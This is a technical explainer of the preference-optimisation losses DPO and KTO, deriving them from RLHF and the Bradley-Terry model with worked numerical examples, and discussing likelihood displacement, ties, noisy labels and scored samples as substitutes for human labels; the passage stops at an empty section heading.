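# DPO, KTO and NPO: the data each needs, and scored samples as a substitute for human preference labels

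## How a language model is trained from human comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) and negative preference optimisation (NPO) are three loss functions for fine-tuning a language model, which means training an already trained model further on a much smaller body of data. All three use responses that a person or a program has judged. DPO takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. KTO takes single responses, each marked desirable or undesirable. NPO takes only examples of what the model should stop producing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This section starts with RLHF because the quantities in the newer losses come from it.

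### The probability of a whole response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt and on everything written so far, and a sampling program draws the next token from that distribution. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities at each step. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write this product as π(y|x), which spelled out is

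π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, so the product becomes tiny. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. The symbol π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses.

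The simplest way to change that distribution is supervised fine-tuning. Someone writes a good response to each of many prompts, and training raises the probability of those responses by minimising −log π(y|x). The loss counts only the response's tokens, because the aim is a model that answers questions, not one that predicts which questions users will ask (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). To make InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI began with about 13,000 training prompts and hired contractors to write the responses (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

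### Why people compare responses

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why training a model to imitate human-written examples falls short. The loss treats all departures from an example alike, so it may penalize an invented fact no more than a harmless synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate every example, including the poor ones. And when the model is used, it continues its own text rather than a person's, so it can drift into situations that the examples never covered.

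Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI models. Lambert counts this among the main intuitions for why comparison data works so well. A comparison also includes an example of what to avoid, which a demonstration lacks.

The early evidence for training on comparisons was strong. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then asked people to choose between each model's summary and one by the person who wrote the post. People preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when the model had 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and was trained with comparisons, but only 43% of the time when it was ten times that size and trained on demonstrations alone. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters.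 After a correction for length, people still preferred the comparison-trained model's summaries at that size to the human ones about 65% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues' best-known finding is that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is a slightly unfair test of training on comparisons, because GPT-3 had not been trained on the demonstrations either. A better test is against a baseline fine-tuned on the demonstrations, which InstructGPT beat 73% of the time. In both studies, however, the comparisons were used in addition to the demonstrations, so neither result shows whether spending the same hours on writing more and better demonstrations would have worked as well.

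Comparisons are relative, which matters a good deal for everything built on them. The chosen response is only the best of those offered, and Lambert points out that all of them may be correct, or all of them wrong. A pair alone therefore doesn't show whether either response is good.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The data for RLHF are preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one that a labeller chose (y_w, the winner) and one that the labeller rejected (y_l, the loser). Ouyang and colleagues sped up collection by having labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives thirty-six. RLHF first uses the pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x,y).

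To get from choices to numbers one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with rewards 2, 1, 0 and −2. If labellers behave as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, they will prefer A to B 73% of the time, because the rewards differ by 1. They will prefer C to D 88% of the time, because the difference is 2, and A to D 98% of the time, because the difference is 4. The first response's reward minus the second's is the logarithm of the odds that labellers prefer the first.

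Nobody observes the rewards, of course, only the choices. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards under which the observed choices are most probable. Engineers usually start from a language model, replace the final layer (the one that produces token probabilities) with one that outputs a single number, and train the result to minimise

loss = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

averaged over the pairs. If the reward model already scores the chosen response 4 points above the rejected one, the loss is only 0.02 and training changes little. If it scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it has them the wrong way round by 1 point, 1.31. The correction is largest where the model's ordering is most wrong.

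In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, reward models predicted labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy for labellers whose data was used in training and 69.6% for those whose data was not. The trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model fitted to such data has little room to do better.

The Bradley-Terry model is limited because it puts all responses to a prompt on one scale and treats disagreement as noise. If half the labellers firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B, the fitted rewards are equal, just as they would be if nobody could tell the two apart. Lambert also notes that measured preferences need not be transitive, whereas a ranking by scores on a single scale always is.

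The other limitation is that comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot show where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. That choice of zero is a convention and does not mark the border between good and bad responses.

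### Maximum reward at a price

Training the policy only to maximise the reward model's score has two problems. The first is that the policy collapses. In the example, the policy with the highest average reward produces A every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that plain reward maximisation always turns a model capable of many responses into a degenerate distribution in this way. The second is that the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to text of a certain kind, and a policy whose responses are very different from that text may produce some that score well but read badly. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score used in training rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

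The remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning, and call it the reference model, π_ref. They measure the distance from it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The logarithm on the right is the log-ratio of a response. It is positive if the policy makes the response more likely than the reference model does, and negative if less likely. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is large when the policy puts much of its probability on responses the reference model would hardly ever produce.

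The objective of RLHF is then, averaged over prompts,

maximise: (average reward of the policy's responses) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the constant β sets the price of moving away. Stiennon and colleagues ascribed two purposes to the penalty, and they match the two dangers: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model was trained.

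For example, suppose the reference model gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and β = 1. The unchanged model has an average reward of 0.1 and no penalty, so its objective is 0.1. A model that always produces A, the best response, has a reward of 2 but a KL divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30, so its objective is −0.30, which is worse than not training at all.

### The ideal policy and its baseline

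The best policy lies somewhere in between, and there is an exact formula for it:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

The ideal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and Perez interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

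The proof, which Rafailov and colleagues give in full, is short. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Putting this expression for the reward into the objective, for one prompt and any policy π, turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a penalty that is zero only if π and π* are the same. So π* is the best policy, and β log Z(x) is the highest value the objective can reach on that prompt.

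For the four responses the arithmetic is as follows.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | exp(reward) | Product | Ideal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 0.37 | 1.32 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.20 | −0.68 |
| D | −2 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.027 | 0.01 | −2.68 |

The products add up to Z = 1.98, and dividing each by Z gives the ideal probabilities. A becomes nearly four times as likely as before, and D's probability falls almost to zero. B is still the most probable response, even though A has the higher reward, because B was three times as likely as A under the reference model.

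The table also shows that A and B gain probability, while C and D lose it. By the rearranged formula, the log-ratio of a response under the ideal policy is (r(x,y) − β log Z(x)) / β. This is positive, and the response gains probability, exactly when its reward exceeds β log Z(x). In the example, β log Z(x) is log 1.98 = 0.68, which lies between C's reward of 0 and B's reward of 1. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) centres its analysis on this rule and calls β log Z(x) an oracle baseline. Its experiments use models that generate images and video, but the algebra is the same for text.

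The baseline of 0.68 is well above the reference model's average reward, which is 0.1 here. It approaches that average when β is very large, and approaches the reward of the best response, 2, when β is very small. At β = 0.5 the baseline is 1.04, just above B's reward, so the ideal policy now lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.27, even though B's reward is the same. Whether a response should become more likely depends on its reward, on what else the reference model might have produced for that prompt, and on β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A mediocre answer to a hard question may therefore exceed the baseline for its prompt when a better answer to an easy question does not.

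Nobody can calculate the baseline exactly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of a hundred tokens. Even estimating it takes a lot of computation, as Rafailov and colleagues note. RLHF therefore approaches the ideal policy by trial and error. A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, adjusts the policy to favour those that score well after the KL penalty, and repeats. This requires running several large models at once and generating new text throughout training. DPO and KTO avoid this loop, and they differ largely in how they deal with the unknown baseline.

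### Scorers in place of people

All of this still requires people to judge the responses, which is expensive. Lambert estimates that a serious collection of human preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, and describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as small. The data also becomes less useful as training continues, because each round produces a new model. Preferences are most useful when the responses are on-policy, meaning sampled from the model being trained or a very recent copy of it. Many teams new to the work therefore skip human data altogether.

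Three kinds of scorer can replace the human labeller. The first is a reward model like the one just described, which developers can train once, or take ready-made, and then apply to any number of new responses. The second is an AI judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to rate a response or choose between two. The third is an answer checker, a program that tests a response against a definite criterion, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem or an instruction to begin every sentence with a certain letter.

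It is not settled how far such scorers can replace people. Lambert reports that academic studies find preference data from AI models performs about as well as human data, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

The scorers also differ in their output. KTO can use a checker's pass or fail directly as a label, and DPO can use a judge's choice between two responses directly as a pair. With numerical scores, someone must first decide which responses to pair for DPO, or which score separates good from bad for KTO.

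## DPO, which learns from pairs of responses

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This is possible because the unknown baseline β log Z(x) cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt.

### From the ideal policy to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the rearranged formula for the ideal policy, in which a response's reward is β times its log-ratio plus the baseline. RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the ideal policy, but the formula can also be used to find a reward for which a given policy is ideal. Every policy has such a reward, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a reward, and one can look for the policy whose reward best explains the labellers' choices.

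The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, that difference is

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = [β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) + β log Z(x)] − [β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) + β log Z(x)]

Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response, so the two β log Z(x) terms are the same number and cancel. What remains is β times the difference between two log-ratios, and a program can calculate both from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the two responses. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model, and writing π for the policy in training, gives the DPO loss:

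loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

averaged over the pairs. This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward, and the difference between the two implicit rewards in a pair is the margin. In the four-response example, where β = 1, the ideal policy gives A a log-ratio of 1.32 and C one of −0.68. The margin is 2, exactly the difference between their rewards.

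Writing the reward as β times a log-ratio doesn't rule out any ideal policy. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same ideal policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that exactly one of them has this form, the one that is zero at the baseline.

The derivation has two consequences for the data. The label carries only an order. A pair made up of a brilliant answer and a hopeless one enters the loss in the same way as a pair over which the labeller hesitated. (Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for rankings of more than two responses, which again uses only the order.)

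The two responses must also share a prompt, or the baselines do not cancel. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 on a prompt with a baseline of 0.68, and another has a reward of 2.5 on an easier prompt with a baseline of 3. With β = 1, the ideal policy makes the first response more likely (its log-ratio is 0.32) and the second less likely (−0.5). If they were paired by reward, the second would be marked as chosen, and DPO would push both probabilities in the wrong direction.

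### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β × σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) × [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ]

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the log-probability of y rises fastest. Training steps go against the gradient, so each step pushes towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one.

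The weight σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) sets the size of the step. It is the probability, under the implicit rewards, that y_l is preferred to y_w. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is 0 and the weight is 0.5. Once the margin r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) reaches 4, the weight is 0.02 and the pair has almost no further influence. If the margin is −4, the weight is 0.98.

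Rafailov and colleagues also tried an older method, unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without any such weight. On the summarisation task, the resulting model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. Without the weight, training keeps lowering the probability of a rejected response long after the model has stopped producing it.

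### The experiments of 2023

The first experiment in the paper that introduced DPO used a classifier's scores in place of human preference labels. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, on film reviews, gave it the first two to eight tokens of 25,000 reviews, and sampled four continuations of each. A ready-made sentiment classifier scored the continuations. The researchers then formed all six possible pairs from each set of four, with the more positive text in each pair as the chosen one.

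The classifier also provided the true reward, which could be compared with the KL divergence from the reference model. Over 22 training runs with several methods, DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. That version had the same objective as DPO and more information, so the result shows how hard PPO is to run well, not that pairs are a better signal than scores.

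The summarisation experiment used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, and chose DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is). DPO also kept its quality at higher temperatures, where PPO's could fall to that of the untrained model. Further supervised fine-tuning on only the summaries people preferred did not significantly improve the results.

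The 4-point lead depends on a judge whose choices change with its instructions. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 47% of the time when asked for the better summary, and 54% when also asked to consider conciseness. People preferred DPO's 58% of the time, which is better evidence than either GPT-4 figure. On news articles, which neither the DPO nor the PPO model had seen in training, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

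The dialogue experiment used Pythia-2.8B and 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, each ending in two responses, one of which a person had chosen. GPT-4 compared the model's responses with the chosen ones. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen responses, and it did about as well as best-of-128, which samples 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The experiment did not properly compare DPO with PPO, because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base model. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute.

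These results made DPO popular, but *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites three later studies in which DPO often did worse than RLHF.

### How the chosen response can become less likely

The loss depends only on the margin, and there are many ways to widen a margin. With β = 0.1:

| Change in log-probability of chosen response | Change in log-probability of rejected response | Margin | Loss |
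|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +5 | −5 | 1 | 0.313 |
| −5 | −15 | 1 | 0.313 |

In the last row, the loss has more than halved, but the chosen response is about 150 times less likely than before. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so the probability that the chosen and rejected responses lost must have gone to other responses, which may not appear in any pair.

This often happens in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihood of chosen responses falls on both training and test pairs. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes.

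A drop in the probability of a chosen response is not always a fault, because "chosen" means only the better of two. In the four-response example, if a labeller compares C with D, C is the chosen response even though the ideal policy halves its probability from 0.40 to 0.20. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the general rule that, in a DPO step, a response gains likelihood if it wins its comparisons more often than the current policy's implicit rewards predict, and loses it if it wins less often.

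In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. They call it benign when equally good responses gain probability, and catastrophic when much worse ones do. They trained three models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a more realistic test, they used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

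DPO can also do less dramatic harm. *TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on dialogue for autism therapy, attributes repetitive loops in DPO-trained models to a drop in the probability of ending a response. DPO is also risky for mathematics, because only a few responses to a problem are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four studies in which DPO tended to weaken mathematical and other reasoning.

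### Why it happens

Cho and colleagues attribute the fall in the chosen response's probability to the shape of the loss. Driving the rejected response's probability to zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the chosen one, and because the logarithm is steep near zero, the rejected response comes to dominate the loss. This explains why the loss permits the fall but not what causes it. The gradient pushes the two log-probabilities in opposite directions with equal force, so if a model could adjust each response separately, the chosen one's probability would rise.

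It cannot, because all responses depend on the same parameters. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l

The first term is the increase in the chosen response's likelihood from training towards it, and the second is the change in that likelihood from training against the rejected response. If the two responses' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's is larger, the second term outweighs the first and the chosen response becomes less likely. *ChainPrune* (2026) calls this coupling gradient entanglement.

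Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the CHES score, which has the same form with the sign reversed. It replaces the gradients with the network's internal vectors, summed over the tokens of each response. The score identified the training pairs that contributed most to the fall, while other similarity measures based on internal vectors or shared tokens did not. The one-word experiments also rule out some earlier explanations, because displacement occurred with short responses, with few training examples, and in models without prior supervised fine-tuning.

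*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that the fall is inevitable. The log-ratio, averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, equals minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. For the ideal policy in the example, the average is −0.58. The argument holds only if the chosen responses are distributed like the reference model's own. That is roughly true if developers have just fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did for dialogue, but not if the chosen responses are much better than what the model usually writes.

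### Remedies

The simplest remedy adds the supervised loss on the chosen response:

loss = DPO loss − α log π(y_w|x)

Cho and colleagues point out that α is hard to set. DPO's part of the push towards the chosen response has a strength of at most β and weakens as the margin grows, while the added part stays at α. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added part is always at least ten times as strong. In their training runs on a half-billion-parameter model, it drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 100%, far from the reference model.

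The added term stops the fall. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tests DPO with such a term, and the implicit reward of chosen responses stayed between −0.072 and +0.052 while that of rejected responses dropped to −14.2. Nearly all of the margin still came from suppressing the rejected responses, and the model got worse at tasks outside its training.

DPO-Positive instead subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

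margin − λ × max(0, −r̂(x,y_w))

In the last row of the table above, r̂(x,y_w) is −0.5. With λ = 5, the margin of 1 becomes −1.5 and the loss is 1.70 instead of 0.31, so lowering the probability of both responses in this way no longer reduces the loss. But the penalty is zero once the chosen response is back at its original probability. In a toy example by Cho and colleagues with four responses per prompt, DPO-Positive kept the chosen response's probability roughly the same for one prompt, but responses outside the pair still became more likely.

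Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits what the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. In the loss, it replaces that response's probability with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. This mixture cannot fall to zero. They prove that, for a single pair and an equal mixture, the chosen response never loses more than half its probability, provided the loss falls at every step. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 with Bounded-DPO, 73.5 with the added likelihood term, 72.7 with plain DPO and 72.5 with DPO-Positive. Each score comes from a single run, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

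*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) drops the reference model and combines three terms. The first raises the likelihood of the chosen response, the second penalises very low probabilities for the tokens of the rejected response, and the third widens the gap between the two responses only until it reaches a set size. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, SLIME beat DPO on all three models tested, for example by 6.15 to 5.15 on Gemma3-4B. On the harder Arena-Hard test, it beat DPO on two models but lost on Llama3.2-3B, by 9.7 to 11.1. Removing the likelihood term hurt performance most, which fits the diagnosis. But Afanasyev and Iov do not report the log-probabilities, so it is unclear how far SLIME prevents the fall.

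Another remedy is to change the data. Razin and colleagues removed the pairs with high CHES scores, which prevented the collapse in refusals more effectively than adding a likelihood term. This is probably the best-supported remedy for a developer worried about safety training, but it requires computing the model's internal vectors for every pair.

New losses may not help much in general. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with 20 variants of DPO, five times each, and none was significantly better than the original. The best variant scored 53.9%, compared with 49.8% for the original. With so few runs and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the study could easily have missed a real gain of a few points, but the result suggests that most variants matter less than their papers imply.

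### Which responses matter

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the rejected responses matter less than the chosen ones, even if the margin between them is all that counts.

They first prove that if a high-reward response never appears in the comparisons, a DPO step leaves its probability unchanged. The proof assumes that each response can be adjusted separately, ignoring the model's shared parameters and the need for probabilities to add up to 1. The theorem as stated is false for a real network, since "Yes" gained probability in Razin and colleagues' experiment without being in the pair. It is still true that DPO does not directly train the model towards good responses that are missing from the data, and any change in their probability is a side effect.

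They also work out which policy minimises the loss when chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

DPO raises a response's probability according to how much more often it appears as chosen than as rejected. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the result is π_w, the distribution of chosen responses, so DPO can do no better than reproduce those responses.

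To test this, Pan and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters and gave each prompt five responses, which a reward model graded from best to worst. They trained the model on different combinations of these responses. For about 41,600 prompts from the UltraFeedback collection, the table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's responses to a fixed competitor's, after correcting for length. Before DPO, the figure was 12.7%.

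| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality adds nearly 11 points, while changing the rejected response moves the result by at most 3. Better chosen responses also widen the quality gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues varied the gap separately. Widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, whereas improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same size added 7 to 9.

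They also compared supervised fine-tuning on the best responses with a form of DPO that used those responses as the chosen ones and the model's own current output as the rejected ones. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning and 37.6% for DPO. The rates are close, as the theory predicts for small β, so a developer who already has excellent responses may gain most of the benefit of DPO by fine-tuning on them.

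A reward model graded the responses and an AI judge produced the win rates, so these findings may be skewed if both models favor responses that people would not. The differences were much smaller on tests with objective answers. In the UltraFeedback runs, accuracy on school mathematics stayed between 78.6% and 80.8% whichever pairs the researchers used. The choice of rejected response also matters because two responses can differ clearly in quality and still have internal representations similar enough to cause likelihood displacement.

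### Ties and noisy labels

DPO has no label for a tie, so developers must either discard a tied pair or mark one response as chosen more or less arbitrarily. Llama 3's DPO data excluded pairs with similar responses, and Qwen2's paired only the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested the effect of keeping ties in DPO's training data. For Chinese-to-English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher one marked as chosen. Adding the tied pairs made the translations worse and kept the policy closer to the reference model.

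The reason lies in the margin that DPO aims for. If labellers prefer y_w to y_l with probability γ, the loss is lowest when

margin = log( γ / (1 − γ) )

For a true tie, γ is 0.5 and the ideal margin is 0, so the policy should keep the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. Tied pairs therefore limit how far the policy moves from the reference model, but a policy trained without them can strongly favor one of two equally good responses. With β = 0.1, the margins on new tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2 after training on clear pairs alone and 4.8 after training on both clear and tied pairs.

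Chen and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry model with one that allows a win, a loss or a tie. In one version, the probability of a win is σ(margin − 1.1), and the remaining probability is split between a tie and a loss. Two equally good responses then tie half the time, and each wins a quarter of the time. Training with explicit tie labels pulls the margin of a tied pair towards zero. Policies trained this way performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model.

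The same formula gives an ideal margin of 2.20 if 90% of labellers would prefer y_w. If random errors then flip a fifth of the labels, only 74% favour y_w, and the ideal margin shrinks to 1.05. Such errors reduce the margin but do not reverse its sign, as long as they average out over many labels for the same pair or for very similar pairs.

However, most datasets have only one label per pair. The observed γ is then 1, so the ideal margin is infinite and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Afanasyev and Iov mention an earlier finding that DPO overfits in this situation and in effect ignores the KL penalty. The weight in the gradient makes wrong labels more harmful. If the policy has correctly learned a margin of 3, a similar pair with the label reversed has a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.05 for a correctly labelled pair.

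Always marking the higher-scoring response as chosen produces labels of this kind. Even a negligible difference in score becomes a firm preference, and repeating the comparison can't reveal the mistake because the scorer always ranks the two responses in the same order.

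## KTO, which learns from responses marked good or bad

Much of the feedback that developers can collect is a user's approval or disapproval of a single response. DPO cannot use this feedback, because the unknown baseline cancels only when two responses to the same prompt are compared. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss that trains on such labels directly and takes its form from a theory of how people value gambles.

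### Gains, losses and a reference point

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain why people turn down gambles that would make them richer on average. Its value function turns an outcome z, such as a sum of money, into a subjective value:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z is at least z₀

v(z) = −λ (z₀ − z)^α if z is below z₀

People feel an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to the reference point z₀. The exponent α is below 1 for most people, so each additional dollar matters less the further the outcome is from z₀ (diminishing sensitivity). The factor λ is above 1 for most people, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion). In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments, the median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25.

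*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble that wins $100 with a probability of 80% and loses $100 otherwise. It pays $60 on average, yet most people would accept far less to give it up. With the median values and a reference point of 0, winning is worth 57.5 and losing −129.5, so the gamble is worth 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5 = 20.1, the same as a guaranteed $30. The full theory also models how people distort probabilities, which KTO leaves out.

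### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues put the log-ratio of a response in the place of the dollars. They then define a family of human-aware losses, or HALOs. Apart from constants and weights, a loss in this family is the average of a value function applied to

(scaled log-ratio of the response) − (average scaled log-ratio of some comparison responses)

DPO and PPO's clipped objective both belong to the family. In DPO, the comparison response is the rejected one and the value function is log σ.

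To test whether belonging to the HALO family matters, the researchers compared two members, DPO and a simplified PPO, with two methods outside it, on seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The HALOs did at least as well at every size, though the difference was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. This is weak evidence for the psychological theory behind the family, because the definition of a HALO requires only that the value function never decreases, not that it shows diminishing sensitivity or loss aversion. The four methods also differ in many other ways.

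The simplified PPO used no reward model. It gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, and it matched DPO on every model except the largest. This suggests that training on good and bad labels might work nearly as well as DPO.

### The loss, term by term

The KTO loss for one response is

λ_D × [1 − σ( β(r − z₀) )] if the response is desirable

λ_U × [1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) )] if it is undesirable

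and training minimises the average over all responses.

- r is the log-ratio of the response.
- z₀ is the reference point, which KTO defines as the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. A response therefore counts as a gain only if its log-ratio is above the average for the policy's own responses.
- σ, the logistic function, replaces the power function of prospect theory, which makes training numerically unstable. It is also steepest at the reference point and flattens out on both sides.
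- β sets how quickly it flattens.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights of desirable and undesirable responses. They replace the loss-aversion factor λ, but both are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion.

Suppose β = 0.1, z₀ = 5 and a response's log-ratio is 15. The logistic function's input is then 1, and the loss is 0.27 if the response is desirable and 0.73 if it is undesirable.

Training treats z₀ as a fixed number at each step. A step on a desirable response therefore always pushes its probability up, and a step on an undesirable one always pushes it down. The reference point affects only the size of the push, which is proportional to

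λ × β × σ( β(r − z₀) ) × [1 − σ( β(r − z₀) )]

KTO thus relies on whoever assigns the labels to set the baseline. It makes a response more likely if someone marked it desirable, whether or not its reward exceeds β log Z(x). In the earlier example of four responses, with β = 1, the labels that agree with the ideal policy are "desirable" for A and B and "undesirable" for C and D. If a strict labeller marks only A desirable, KTO will make B less likely, along with C and D.

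KTO's z₀ does not serve as the baseline either. Under the ideal policy in that example, z₀ is 0.45, which is above B's log-ratio of 0.32, even though B is one of the responses that should gain probability.

### Estimating the reference point

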